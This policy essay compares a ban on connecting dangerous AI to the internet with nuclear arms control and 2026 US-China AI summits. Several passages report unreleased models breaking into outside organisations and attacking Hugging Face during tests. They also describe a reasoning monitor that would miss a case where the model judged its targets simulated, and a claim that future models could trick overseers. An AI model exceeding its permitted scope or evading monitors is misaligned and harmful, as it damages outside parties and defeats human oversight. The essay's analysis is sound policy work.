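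Companies have a motive to connect the models they use internally, because doing so speeds up research. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code Anthropic added to its own software, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks*. A laboratory that moved its best model to a sealed room would have to copy code in and out by hand, while its rivals' models worked directly in their companies' code. Safety research also creates some pressure to connect models. The AI Security Institute connected its tests to the internet because sealed tests would have understated what the models could do.

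An owner could have any of these motives without thinking that the system is safe or that a rival is about to connect one, but fear of rivals adds to them. Marks, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September, said that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors (Fortune, 2026). Chalmers had heard similar reasoning about nations from cadets and staff at West Point, the American military academy. They agreed that the US government would not try to prevent advanced AI, because doing so would make a foreign power more likely to create it first. They were discussing whether to build such a system, but an official could apply the same reasoning to connecting one to the internet.

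### Keeping the strongest models inside the company

Developers have sometimes held models back. In 2019 OpenAI at first released only a weaker version of GPT-2, an early language model, for fear that the full one would spread misinformation. Understanding AI's *Why Anthropic believes its latest model is too dangerous to release* calls that concern "overblown" in hindsight, but takes the case for withholding Mythos Preview more seriously. It suggests that companies may begin to routinely keep their best models for themselves.

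By November, people inside Anthropic and OpenAI were debating whether to release their strongest internal models. Mills reports that many employees no longer believed this could be done safely. Some wanted to reserve future frontier models for internal use. The companies could still sell what the models produced, for example in science or mathematics. Others thought the companies should stop training new models entirely. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases.

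If a company uses a model internally instead of releasing it, criminals can't give it instructions and rivals can't train their own models on its answers. The company can also still release it later.

An Anthropic spokesperson replied to Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that the company's responsibility begins in training and covers its own use of its models. Anthropic has a commercial interest in being able to release its models, but the year's incidents support the claim. One of the models that broke into outside systems was an unreleased Anthropic research model, and unreleased models also carried out the attack on Hugging Face, with no ordinary customers involved in either case.

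Internal models may have fewer safeguards than public ones. Anthropic found that the filters on its public model Claude Fable 5 would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth, but the models in those incidents were running without the filters because testers wanted to see their full abilities. One of the company's newer monitors, which reads a model's reasoning after the event, would have missed the Mythos 5 case because the reasoning led it to classify the targets as simulated. A researcher who spoke to Mills expects the problem to get worse, since models smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully".

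Whether an internal model is isolated depends on what its owner lets it do. A company could run the model on sealed machines until it understood the model better, but few companies have a reason to. Anthropic said it had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to allow more security work. A ban that applied only once a model was connected to the internet would not require even that delay.

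## What nuclear arms control achieved and how AI differs

From 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union made a series of agreements to limit nuclear weapons, which each feared in the other's hands. Most of the agreements held for years, although neither side trusted the other. They worked best when each government could see for itself what the other was doing, which would be much harder under a ban on connecting dangerous AI to the internet.

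### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 Bernard Baruch, an adviser to President Truman, presented the first and most ambitious proposal for nuclear arms control to the United Nations. The United States would hand over its bombs and share its nuclear secrets, and an international authority would become the only owner of atomic weapons. The Soviet representative, Andrei Gromyko, rejected the plan, and three years later the Soviet Union had its own bomb.

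*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. They attribute the failure of the Baruch Plan to growing Cold War hostility, fears for national sovereignty, too much secrecy and domestic politics. According to one, the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to make American nuclear dominance permanent. The suspicion was reasonable, because the United States would have kept its bombs until the controls were working, while Soviet scientists would have had to stop work on theirs first.

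China would raise the same objection to an AI treaty that froze the American lead. A ban on connecting a dangerous AI to the internet should be easier for China to accept than a ban on training, because it could keep trying to catch up.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, five countries that already had nuclear weapons could keep them, while the other members promised not to acquire any. In return, those other members got access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise of disarmament talks. According to Kissinger and Allison's *The Path to AI Arms Control* (2023), 186 countries have given up the right to their own nuclear arsenals, and only nine have nuclear weapons.

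*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) offers the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as a precedent for AI because it combines legal commitments with an independent body to check them, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, explains that each state declares how much nuclear material it has and where. Inspectors then measure the material, compare buildings with their declared layouts and keep the sites under surveillance. The agency relies partly on tips from national intelligence services to find secret sites.

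The original system concentrated on declared sites, and Iraq came close to building a bomb despite it. Governments responded by strengthening the rules, which made it politically easier for inspectors to visit suspicious sites that a state had not declared. Baker found no known major failure under the stronger system. That is encouraging, although an undiscovered programme would not appear in the record.

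### SALT I and the ABM Treaty

President Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed two agreements in Moscow on May 26, 1972, after two and a half years of negotiation. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty let each country build missile defences in only two areas. It limited defences because a country that could shield itself from retaliation might be tempted to strike first, and its rival might then attack before the shield was ready. The Interim Agreement, which came out of the same Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I), capped the number of long-range missile launchers on both sides.

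Neither side's inspectors entered the other's territory to check compliance with SALT I. According to *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I*, a State Department history, researchers had worked intensively on ways to check an agreement without such access. The result was "national technical means", in practice mainly satellites. Each side also promised not to interfere with the other's monitoring or deliberately hide things from it.

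Missile silos were easy to count from satellite images because they are large, take a long time to build and cannot move. But the images did not show how many warheads each missile carried. The agreement therefore limited launchers rather than warheads, and both countries went on fitting more warheads to each missile.

### The INF Treaty

In the 1970s the Soviet Union began deploying the SS-20, a missile with three warheads that could reach all of Western Europe. Its crews could move and hide it, so satellites alone could not reliably monitor it. NATO, the Western military alliance, answered in 1979 with an offer to negotiate and a plan to put 572 American missiles in Europe if the talks failed. Formal talks began in 1981. The Soviet delegation walked out in 1983, when the American missiles started to arrive, and returned in 1985.

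The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in December 1987, banned all ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles by the middle of 1991. The Soviet Union had more of them, so it had to destroy more. The On-Site Inspection Agency's *INF Treaty On-Site Inspections* (1994) lists 1,846 Soviet missiles and 846 American ones.

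The treaty also allowed American and Soviet officials to inspect each other's military sites for the first time. They checked the initial declarations, watched the missiles being destroyed and made short-notice visits afterwards. By June 1994 American inspectors had made about 450 visits, and Soviet and later Russian inspectors had made about 270. Up to 30 inspectors from each side also lived outside one factory in the other's country, at Votkinsk in Russia and Magna in Utah, and checked the vehicles that came out.

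According to the U.S. Department of State's *Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*, inspectors needed to watch the factory at Votkinsk because it could legally make a permitted missile with a stage that looked like part of a banned one. They had equipment that distinguished missile types by the neutrons each type gave off. The total ban also made verification easier, because a single SS-20 was enough to prove a violation, whereas under a cap inspectors would have had to find and count them all.

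The inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty provided. American intelligence later found a suspected breach without them, and in 2014 the United States accused Russia of breaking the ban with a new cruise missile. But detection did not preserve the treaty, and the United States withdrew in 2019.

It is hard to say how much credit the treaties deserve for the Cold War's peaceful end. The biggest cuts came while Mikhail Gorbachev was reforming the Soviet Union and wanted better relations with the West, and he might have reduced his forces anyway. The inspections did give each side a way to confirm that the other's missiles were gone.

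### New START and its expiry

New START, signed in 2010, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023 but said it would keep to the limits. The treaty expired in February 2026. The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) reports that President Trump did not try to negotiate a successor and turned down President Putin's offer to keep respecting the main limits. His secretary of state, Marco Rubio, called for a new kind of agreement that would include China.

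*(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides talked. There was still no dialogue when the six months ended, according to *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) in the Russian newspaper Kommersant.

In November the American, Chinese and Russian presidents met in Shenzhen and promised a "dialogue on reducing nuclear risks", but set no date. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) notes that China has always refused three-way cuts because its arsenal is much smaller than the other two countries' arsenals. China's objection resembles the Soviet objection to the Baruch Plan, and it is a bad sign for an AI treaty. Governments with decades of practice at counting warheads have let their last limits lapse, partly because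 a third power had grown strong enough to matter. AI has only two leading powers for now, which should make bargaining simpler.

### A ban that nobody checked

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, forbids states to develop, produce or stockpile germs as weapons, but it has no system for verifying compliance. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history, which employed tens of thousands of people, many of them at supposedly civilian research institutes. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, deaths that Soviet officials blamed on bad meat. Russian President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

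*The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), which compares AI with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, describes biological weapons as unreliable, hard to control and often of little military use, which should have put them among the easier weapons to give up. But Ken Alibek, who helped run the Soviet biological weapons programme and later moved to the United States, wrote that he and his colleagues never believed the Americans had ended theirs. In a trust dilemma, that belief is enough to make a state cheat, and the Biological Weapons Convention gave the Soviet Union no way to check it.

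An AI laboratory is more like a germ laboratory than a missile base, because civilian work can serve as cover and satellite photographs reveal little about what the staff are doing. The potential gain from strong AI is also much larger than from germ weapons. Most members of the Biological Weapons Convention appear to have complied with it, so a ban without inspections has some value. But the Soviet Union, one of the two states whose compliance mattered most, violated it.

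### AI compared with nuclear weapons

| | Nuclear weapons | AI | Effect on a ban on connection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting | Missiles and silos are large objects | Inspectors can count chips and buildings, but not copies of a model | Mixed |
| Visible tests | Explosions and missile flights set off distant sensors | Tests happen inside a data centre | Hurts |
| Civilian use | Mainly power stations, which are separate from weapons | Most industries, often with the same model | Hurts, but less than it would hurt a ban on military AI |
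| Ownership | Governments | Mostly companies | Hurts, because companies earn money from connected models |
| Copying | Requires rare material and large plants | Requires a storage drive | Hurts |
| Speed of change | Years | Months | Hurts, though a rule about network links dates more slowly than one about abilities |
| Shared fear | Each side expected a war to destroy it | The governments may not agree on the danger | Hurts unless they come to agree |

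Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* that "count-and-cap" treaties suit weapons but not a general-purpose technology. They point out that the same model can write a legal brief and then a phishing campaign, and an inspector would find nothing changed. (They say that Anthropic's Claude largely wrote this part of their article.) The objection is strong against a treaty that permits some uses of AI and forbids others. It is weaker against a ban on connecting an AI to the internet, because an inspector would look for a link to an outside network and would not need to know what the model was doing.

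Baker thinks inspectors could count chips much as the IAEA accounts for nuclear material. Large training runs need thousands of specialised chips, and Baker concludes that, with enough preparation, checking them would be no harder than tasks nuclear inspectors have managed. The preparation includes methods of inspecting chips without exposing the owner's data. But the argument concerns training, and a government could run a finished model on far fewer chips than it took to train. A copy secretly connected to the internet would therefore be easier to hide than a secret training run.

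**Copying.** INF inspectors could confirm that a missile was gone by watching its destruction, but nobody can be sure that a developer has deleted every copy of a model. At one byte per parameter, a model with three trillion parameters takes up about three terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. The inspectors at Votkinsk only had to check vehicles large enough to hold a missile, while guards outside a sealed data centre would have to search people for small drives. Hatz notes that the release of a model's weights has no direct nuclear parallel. Soviet spies stole valuable secrets from the American bomb project, but their country still had to produce the plutonium, whereas someone who steals a model's weights needs only enough computers to run it.

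**Tests.** A network of about 300 stations listens for nuclear explosions and samples the air for their traces. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that AI has no equivalent of these physical measurements or of the neutron detectors used under the INF Treaty. Researchers who study the inner workings of models cannot yet produce evidence of danger that all experts would accept. This matters more for deciding which systems are dangerous enough for the ban to cover than for detecting whether one is connected. But a secret connection might also be undetectable from a distance, since even organisations that Anthropic's models broke into during tests had not noticed.

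**Private ownership.** AI companies sell access to their models, which nobody did with nuclear missiles, and they would keep competing for customers even if their governments stopped competing for military power. Companies do sometimes accept international controls. In the RAND collection by Kreps and colleagues, Vaynman and Volpe write that American chemical firms took part in the Chemical Weapons Convention, which exposes their plants to inspection, because exclusion could have cost them $600 million a year. But those firms could still sell nearly everything they made, whereas a ban on connecting the strongest models to the internet would take away some of the AI companies' most valuable sales.

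**Speed.** The INF Treaty took six years from the first formal talks to the signing, and destroying the missiles took three more. In 2026, AI models advanced from the AI Security Institute's small test network to its hardest one in only eight months. If negotiators began by listing the dangerous systems of the day, the list would be out of date long before they finished.

Of the conditions that helped nuclear arms control, mutual vulnerability may be the hardest to reproduce with AI. Kissinger and Allison report that by 1962 American intelligence expected Soviet retaliation to kill perhaps 62 million Americans, even after a successful American first strike. One work in Hatz's review argues that the NPT became possible only when both superpowers were vulnerable and saw a common interest in stopping the spread of the bomb. Hiroshima had already shown everyone what a single bomb could do. AI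 has had no comparable disaster, and President Trump has dismissed warnings of one.

But the two superpowers cooperated before they fully agreed about the danger. Kissinger and Allison point out that even while competing for superiority, the two countries tolerated each other's surveillance, and they banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere because fallout harmed their own citizens. The United States and China could likewise agree about an AI that escapes its owner's control, even if they disagree about almost everything else, because it might harm either country. They would find it harder to agree about an AI that obeys its owner, because each may want to use one against the other.

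### Limiting what a state does with its AI

Most nuclear treaties limited what states owned or tested. The INF Treaty required each side to destroy the missiles it covered and never have such weapons again. A hidden missile violated the treaty for as long as it existed, so inspectors who missed it in March might still find it in June. But a state could connect a dangerous AI to the internet for an hour and unplug it before inspectors arrived. The AI might also do its harm within that hour, whereas a country that hid a few SS-20 missiles had not yet fired them.

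Destroying the missiles also made it slower to reverse course. A government that changed its mind would have had to reopen factories and run test flights, which its rival would probably have seen. A ban on connection would leave finished systems in place, and someone could put them to use by plugging in a cable. The NPT is a closer precedent in this respect, because it lets states own reactors and nuclear fuel and has inspectors check that they don't turn the material into weapons. But turning fuel into a bomb takes many more steps than connecting a computer.

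The 1963 test ban did limit an act, by prohibiting nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space. It left out underground tests, which were harder to detect from abroad, because the two sides could not agree on inspections. Both sides continued testing underground. A secret internet connection would probably also be hard to detect, so this precedent suggests that governments would want a much better way to detect one before they signed an agreement.

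A ban on connecting a dangerous AI to the internet has one political advantage over a ban on building it, which is that a government could keep its system as long as the system stayed isolated. According to Kissinger and Allison, no great power has ever given up developing a technology that it feared a rival might use to threaten its survival. They therefore dismiss calls to pause or abolish advanced AI as repeats of failed nuclear proposals.

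### Two readings of the analogy

Kissinger, a former secretary of state who had negotiated with Moscow over SALT I, and Allison, a Harvard political scientist, didn't think nuclear treaties could simply be copied for AI. They stressed that private companies lead in AI, that it is digital and hard to count, and that it moves too fast for long negotiations. But they learned from the Cold War that bitter enemies could still find "islands of shared interests", and they saw a chance for the United States and China to do so while only those two countries could train the most advanced models.

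Their proposal began with a private conversation between the two presidents. Each would explain how he saw the risks, what his country was doing about the most dangerous uses, and how it kept its companies from exporting those risks. American and Chinese scientists would then advise the two leaders. At home, a national commission would propose mandatory safeguards, including tests for extreme risks before a company released a model. Formal negotiations among the countries with advanced AI would follow, and eventually an agency comparable to the IAEA.

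This is a plausible way to begin, but it doesn't settle how to verify compliance, which is the hardest part. Kissinger and Allison acknowledged that restraint had emerged where each side could verify what the other was doing, and that AI deployment is difficult to observe, but they did not explain what their agency's inspectors would look at.

Vaynman and Volpe think such an agency would fail. Because AI's civilian and military uses are so alike, they place it in an arms-control "dead zone", where a meaningful inspection would expose too many secrets. States could accept IAEA inspectors because a visit to a nuclear power plant revealed little about their armed forces. Vaynman and Volpe propose a "cartel" of leading states and companies instead of a universal treaty. Its members would make military AI recognisably different from civilian AI, for example by giving it distinctive hardware or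 digital markings.

Governments have created such differences before. In the 1960s the superpowers deployed their long-range missiles and space rockets in much the same way. By the 1970s they were putting the missiles in hardened underground silos and keeping the space rockets above ground, so an observer could tell them apart. Vaynman and Volpe reject conventional arms control for AI, but one of the cartel's possible rules is to develop military AI in places with no physical link to civilian networks. This rule is close to a ban on connection, and it suggests that a treaty might require dangerous systems to run only in buildings designed for inspection.

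Dodge and Hochberg object to any AI arms control with China. They expect China to cheat and use the delay to catch up, while American courts enforce the treaty on American companies. Their evidence that China would cheat is mainly its record on trade agreements, together with German evasion of the Treaty of Versailles and Soviet conduct during the Cold War. The Soviet biological weapons programme supports their view, but Baker's record of the best-verified nuclear treaties counts against it, because the verification systems caught every known attempt at a serious violation. Whether a country would gain by cheating therefore depends largely on how well the other side could detect it.

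Vaynman and Volpe add that even their cartel could work only if a member that cheated could not keep its advantage secret for long, and if that advantage were small enough for the others to survive it. They assume that being first to build strong AI would not let a state eliminate its rivals. If governments believe it would, the fear that drives them to race is also a reason to refuse an agreement.

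## What meetings between national leaders can settle

Kissinger and Allison wanted AI arms control to begin with a private conversation between the American and Chinese presidents. President Trump and President Xi met three times between May and November 2026 and discussed AI each time. They agreed that their governments would keep talking, set up a channel for AI incidents, and keep humans involved in major military decisions. None of the commitments reported so far stops either country from connecting an AI to the internet or releasing one.

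### What leaders can do that their officials cannot

National leaders can offer concessions that negotiators can't, because a negotiator works from instructions and can't give away something another ministry controls. If China offered to restrict its AI in exchange for American chips, for example, only the president could overrule both the officials who control chip exports and the generals who want fewer restrictions on military AI.

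Leaders also give their officials permission to talk. In an account of the May summit on the Chinese foreign ministry's website, Foreign Minister Wang Yi said that the presidents' contacts had provided "strategic direction" and that, with their authorisation, diplomats had kept in touch. A summit date also forces ministries that have argued for months to produce a text before the leaders arrive.

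A meeting can also change what each leader believes about the other. In a trust dilemma, whether they race depends on that belief, and the leader who would give the order to race is a better source on a country's intentions than a deputy. But a leader who planned to cheat would give the same assurances as one who planned to comply.

Leaders can't settle technical definitions in two days of talks, and they can't check each other's compliance by meeting. They may also be unable to commit their own countries. Jimmy Carter and Leonid Brezhnev signed the second strategic arms treaty, SALT II, in Vienna in June 1979. The Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan that December, and the US Senate never voted on the treaty. Both countries still roughly kept to its limits for several years, so the signatures had some effect without the force of law.

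### Reykjavik, October 1986

The meeting between Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev in Iceland on October 11 and 12, 1986, shows how much progress two leaders can make in a weekend. In 2006, the National Security Archive, a research institute at George Washington University, published American and Soviet notes of the conversations as *The Reykjavik File*.

Reagan's side expected a short working meeting to prepare for a full summit, but Gorbachev arrived with a package of proposals. Each country would halve its long-range nuclear weapons, and both would remove their intermediate-range missiles from Europe. Gorbachev dropped the earlier Soviet demand to count British and French missiles. In return, he wanted both countries to promise to stay in the 1972 ABM Treaty, which limited missile defences, for at least ten years, and to test the space-based parts of any missile defence only in laboratories.

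The condition was aimed at the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research programme Reagan had announced in 1983 to find ways of shooting down missiles, including from space. Reagan saw it as a way to make nuclear weapons useless. Gorbachev feared that it would let the United States attack without risking retaliation, or put weapons in orbit.

A group led by Paul Nitze, a veteran American negotiator, and Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the head of the Soviet general staff, worked through the night. By morning they had agreed to limit each side to 6,000 warheads and 1,600 missiles and bombers. The leaders then settled on 100 intermediate-range warheads each, with none in Europe. Negotiators in Geneva had failed for years to agree on these questions.

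On the second afternoon, both sides made larger offers. The Americans proposed to halve long-range weapons in five years and eliminate all ballistic missiles in the next five. The Soviets proposed to eliminate all long-range nuclear weapons over the same ten years, including bombers, in which the United States was stronger. Reagan said he would be happy to get rid of every nuclear weapon. Gorbachev replied that they could do it, and Secretary of State George Shultz said, "Let's do it."

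They still disagreed about whether to confine SDI testing to laboratories. Reagan was willing to stay in the ABM Treaty for ten years, but he said he had promised Americans not to give up SDI, and that keeping it in the laboratory would kill it. He offered to share the finished technology. Gorbachev didn't believe him, and pointed out that the United States would not even sell the Soviet Union equipment for dairies. Reagan asked him to give way as a personal favour. Gorbachev answered that people in Moscow would call him a fool if he agreed to huge cuts while the Americans tested weapons in space. The meeting ended that evening with nothing signed.

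The two men nearly agreed on a sentence, but they were much further from a workable treaty. They had no plan for verifying the elimination of thousands of warheads, and they had not consulted America's allies. Margaret Thatcher, the British prime minister, flew to the United States in November to urge Reagan to focus on smaller cuts. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, warned Reagan that eliminating ballistic missiles within ten years would be very risky.

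But each side now knew what the other would accept. In February 1987 Gorbachev stopped insisting that a deal on intermediate-range missiles depend on a deal on SDI, and that December the two leaders signed the INF Treaty, which eliminated those missiles. The limits of 6,000 warheads and 1,600 missiles and bombers reappeared in the START I treaty of 1991. Gorbachev's need to cut military spending also helped bring about these treaties. Reykjavik contributed mainly by making public the leaders' own concessions, which would have been awkward to take back.

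### What counts as a laboratory

A rule that a dangerous AI must stay inside its developer's closed systems resembles Gorbachev's condition. It would allow research but prohibit one kind of use outside those systems, and the parties would have to agree on what counts as outside.

Gerard Smith, who led the American delegation at the ABM Treaty talks, told the Senate in 1972 that the treaty's ban on developing certain defences began when a device left the laboratory for field tests. The negotiators chose that point partly because satellites could detect field tests but not work inside laboratories. In 1985 the Reagan administration adopted a looser reading that allowed it to test space-based defences using new technology, such as lasers. So when Reagan offered at Reykjavik in 1986 to respect the treaty, he and Gorbachev meant different things.

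Nobody at Reykjavik defined "laboratory." When Shultz visited Moscow in April 1987, Gorbachev told him that the term covered work on the ground in institutes, factories and test ranges, which was broader than many Americans had assumed. Jack Matlock, Reagan's adviser on the Soviet Union, later argued that SDI would have needed about ten years of laboratory research anyway, so confining it to the laboratory might have made little difference. If he was right, the leaders gave up a sweeping disarmament deal over the word "laboratory" without checking whether they meant the same thing by it.

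Each government would probably favour a definition of "laboratory" that suited how its own AI companies work. Chinese developers have rented chips in other countries, so a Chinese model might connect to its own laboratory over the public internet. An American company might count its internal coding network as part of the laboratory, and an army might count a classified network connected to weapons.

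The old solution of drawing the line where satellites could see it would not help. A space-based laser has to leave the building for a realistic test, while someone can connect an AI to the internet without moving it. If the leaders signed a text that said only "laboratory", each could be satisfied with it and later accuse the other of cheating. Reagan and Gorbachev took a similar risk in December 1987, when they promised to observe the ABM Treaty "as signed in 1972" without settling how to read it. This kept the dispute from holding up the INF Treaty but left SDI unresolved.

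### The 1963 hotline

Leaders can also agree on how to speak to each other in an emergency. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, a long letter from Nikita Khrushchev offering a way out took roughly 12 hours to reach President Kennedy. Two days later Khrushchev had his decision to withdraw the missiles read out on Moscow radio, because diplomatic channels were too slow.

On June 20, 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a direct link, which opened on August 30. It used a pair of teleprinter circuits rather than telephones. Because messages were written, each side had an exact text to translate and think about before answering. The agreement required both governments to keep the link working and deliver messages promptly to their leaders, but it did not specify when either had to send one.

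The hotline was meant to prevent a war from starting through a misunderstanding. In June 1967, during the Six-Day War, Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*, and the United States sent aircraft towards it. President Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that the planes were going to help the ship, so that Soviet commanders would not think the United States was joining the war.

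In 1971 the two countries also promised, in a separate agreement, to notify each other immediately of an accidental or unauthorised incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon. None of this limited how many weapons they built. The Soviet arsenal grew from about 4,000 warheads in 1963 to about 40,000 in 1986.

### From California to Beijing

American and Chinese leaders first took up AI in November 2023, when President Biden and President Xi met in California and announced a new channel for consultation about it. Brookings' *A roadmap for a US-China AI dialogue* advised the two governments to choose a few concrete problems, because the channel might otherwise become a forum for the "ritual airing of grievances".

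American and Chinese officials held the first meeting in Geneva on May 14, 2024. The Chinese government's website, gov.cn, called the exchange "in-depth, professional and constructive", but according to China-US Focus, it produced no concrete decisions and no joint statement. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the American team came from the National Security Council and the State Department and concentrated on AI safety and security risks, while China seemed to treat the talks more as a way to steady the whole relationship.

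The clearest commitment of that period came when Biden and Xi met in Lima, Peru, on November 16, 2024. The White House said they had affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", and China's account used nearly the same words. The United States had already made this its policy in 2022, so the statement mattered mainly because China joined it. Under the statement, both countries can still use AI to spot incoming missiles or advise the person who decides. The two governments held no more formal talks on AI until 2026.

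Trump visited Beijing from May 13 to 15, 2026. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that four days after he left, China's foreign ministry announced that he and Xi Jinping had held "constructive exchanges" on AI and agreed to a dialogue between their governments. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society, an American research and cultural organisation, links China's interest to the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Chinese officials at first suspected that the Americans were exaggerating, but then began to worry that American companies could develop such tools, keep them from China and leave Chinese telephone networks and infrastructure open to attack. Lee thinks this gives China a real incentive to agree on rules about misuse, cyberattacks and crisis communication,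 though it also wants to adopt AI agents quickly.

Leaders can agree on a phrase but mean different things by it. At the Beijing summit, both governments announced a "constructive relationship of strategic stability". Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. Agreed to ‘Strategic Stability’ in Beijing*, compared their accounts and found that the White House meant a calmer rivalry that would allow trade deals. China's version also asked the United States to respect its "core interests", including Taiwan, which the White House account left out.

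### Washington, September 2026

In September, American and Chinese officials held what Beijing called their first dialogue on AI, as part of trade talks in the United States. China's commerce ministry disclosed the dialogue on September 24 but gave no details, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Security officials had led the American side in 2024, but this time Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who handles trade with China, took the leading role. That gives the talks a senior sponsor, but it may also tempt both sides to bargain over AI safety as they would over trade.

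Xi was in Washington from September 23 to 25, and both governments published the results. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two texts, which match closely. Each announces a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. But the White House text has "SI", for "super intelligence", wherever the Chinese one has "AI". Trump prefers "SI" as the name for the whole technology, so here it doesn't mean AI far beyond human ability. The White House said that the two sides had agreed to use the term, although the Chinese text doesn't use it. The texts also differ on the date of the next exchange, which is "by November 2026" in the White House version and "in November 2026" in China's.

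These differences hardly matter in an agreement to talk. But the effect of a treaty prohibiting the release of "superintelligence" would depend on whether the word covered every chatbot or only systems that nobody has yet built.

Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists the AI dialogue seventh. It also says the two militaries agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. On September 28 a reporter asked China's foreign ministry whether the dialogue was a sufficient framework for governing AI worldwide. The spokesman, Guo Jiakun, replied that China wanted the United Nations to be the main channel, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

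The incident channel resembles the hotline of 1963 more than the agreement of 1971. As Berkowitz points out, it isn't clear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other. The channel could still be valuable. If an American model under test broke into a Chinese power company, as models broke into real organisations this year, Chinese officials might reasonably take it for an attack by the US government. The US could use the channel to explain the accident quickly and help the company shut the model out.

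Washington could send that message only if it knew what had happened. Anthropic didn't find its January break-in until after it began reviewing old tests in July. Beijing would also have to believe the explanation. In 1967 Soviet forces could watch where the American planes went, but Chinese officials would have no comparable way to tell an escaped test from an attack that Washington wanted to disown.

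### Shenzhen, November 2026

In a speech on November 10, Bessent said he expected the two countries to use the dialogue to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This is the closest either government has come to discussing release. The exchange would let each country learn how the other tests its models, but would not require anyone to run a test or withhold a model that failed.

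Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on November 19, during a summit of Asian and Pacific economies. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes a warm meeting in which Trump told Xi that there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". The remark is somewhat reassuring for now, but it also suggests that the arrangement depends heavily on two men.

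Trump told NBC that both leaders thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails" on AI. He added that they had not discussed what the minimum was, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). He also said that day that he opposed strong regulation of AI and would not allow it. Most people would consider a global ban on connecting or releasing certain systems a strong regulation, so Trump's guardrails are presumably much weaker than that.

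Bessent described a more specific understanding on television the next day, but AsiaOne quotes three different versions of it. He said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions", and that neither side should launch a "major military operation" without a human being involved. The broadest version would cover a drone choosing its target, while the narrowest might cover little more than starting a war, which few governments would leave to a machine anyway. In the same interview, Bessent said that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

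It is unclear whether the official dialogue met in November as planned. Press accounts of the Shenzhen meeting describe the presidents' conversation about AI but mention no separate session between officials. The governments may count the leaders' meeting as the promised exchange, or the September session may have satisfied the American wording, "by November".

### What the commitments require

| Meeting | Commitment | What each government has to do | What remains undefined |
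|---|---|---|---|
| Lima, November 2024 | Human control over the use of nuclear weapons | Leave that decision to a person | How far AI may shape the decision |
| Beijing, May 2026 | A dialogue on AI | Send officials to talk | Subjects and dates |
| Washington, September 2026 | A regular dialogue and a channel for incidents | Meet again and set up the channel | Which incidents to report, and how soon |
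| Shenzhen, November 2026 | "Minimum guardrails" | Nothing specific | What the guardrails are |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Human involvement in major military operations | Have a person take part | "Major" and "involved" |

All five are political promises, with no reported inspections and no penalties. The two about weapons concern who makes a decision. A government could keep both and still connect its strongest AI to the internet and to its army's networks, as long as a person approved each major operation. A company could publish the weights of a dangerous model without breaking any of them.

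### Hopeful and sceptical readings

Optimists think the summits could lead to regular negotiation. An article from Fudan University (2026), in Shanghai, argued that the May summit had moved AI into a more pragmatic framework and that long-term prospects for cooperation were promising. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the September summit brought no major breakthroughs, but that analysts valued its new working groups because they could keep disputes from escalating. Liu similarly values the trade boards created in May because, unlike one-off purchases of aircraft and soybeans, they give the two governments a standing place to bargain.

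Some historical evidence supports the optimists. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere less than seven weeks after they agreed to the hotline. But the Cuban missile crisis prompted both steps, so the hotline may have done little to bring about the test ban.

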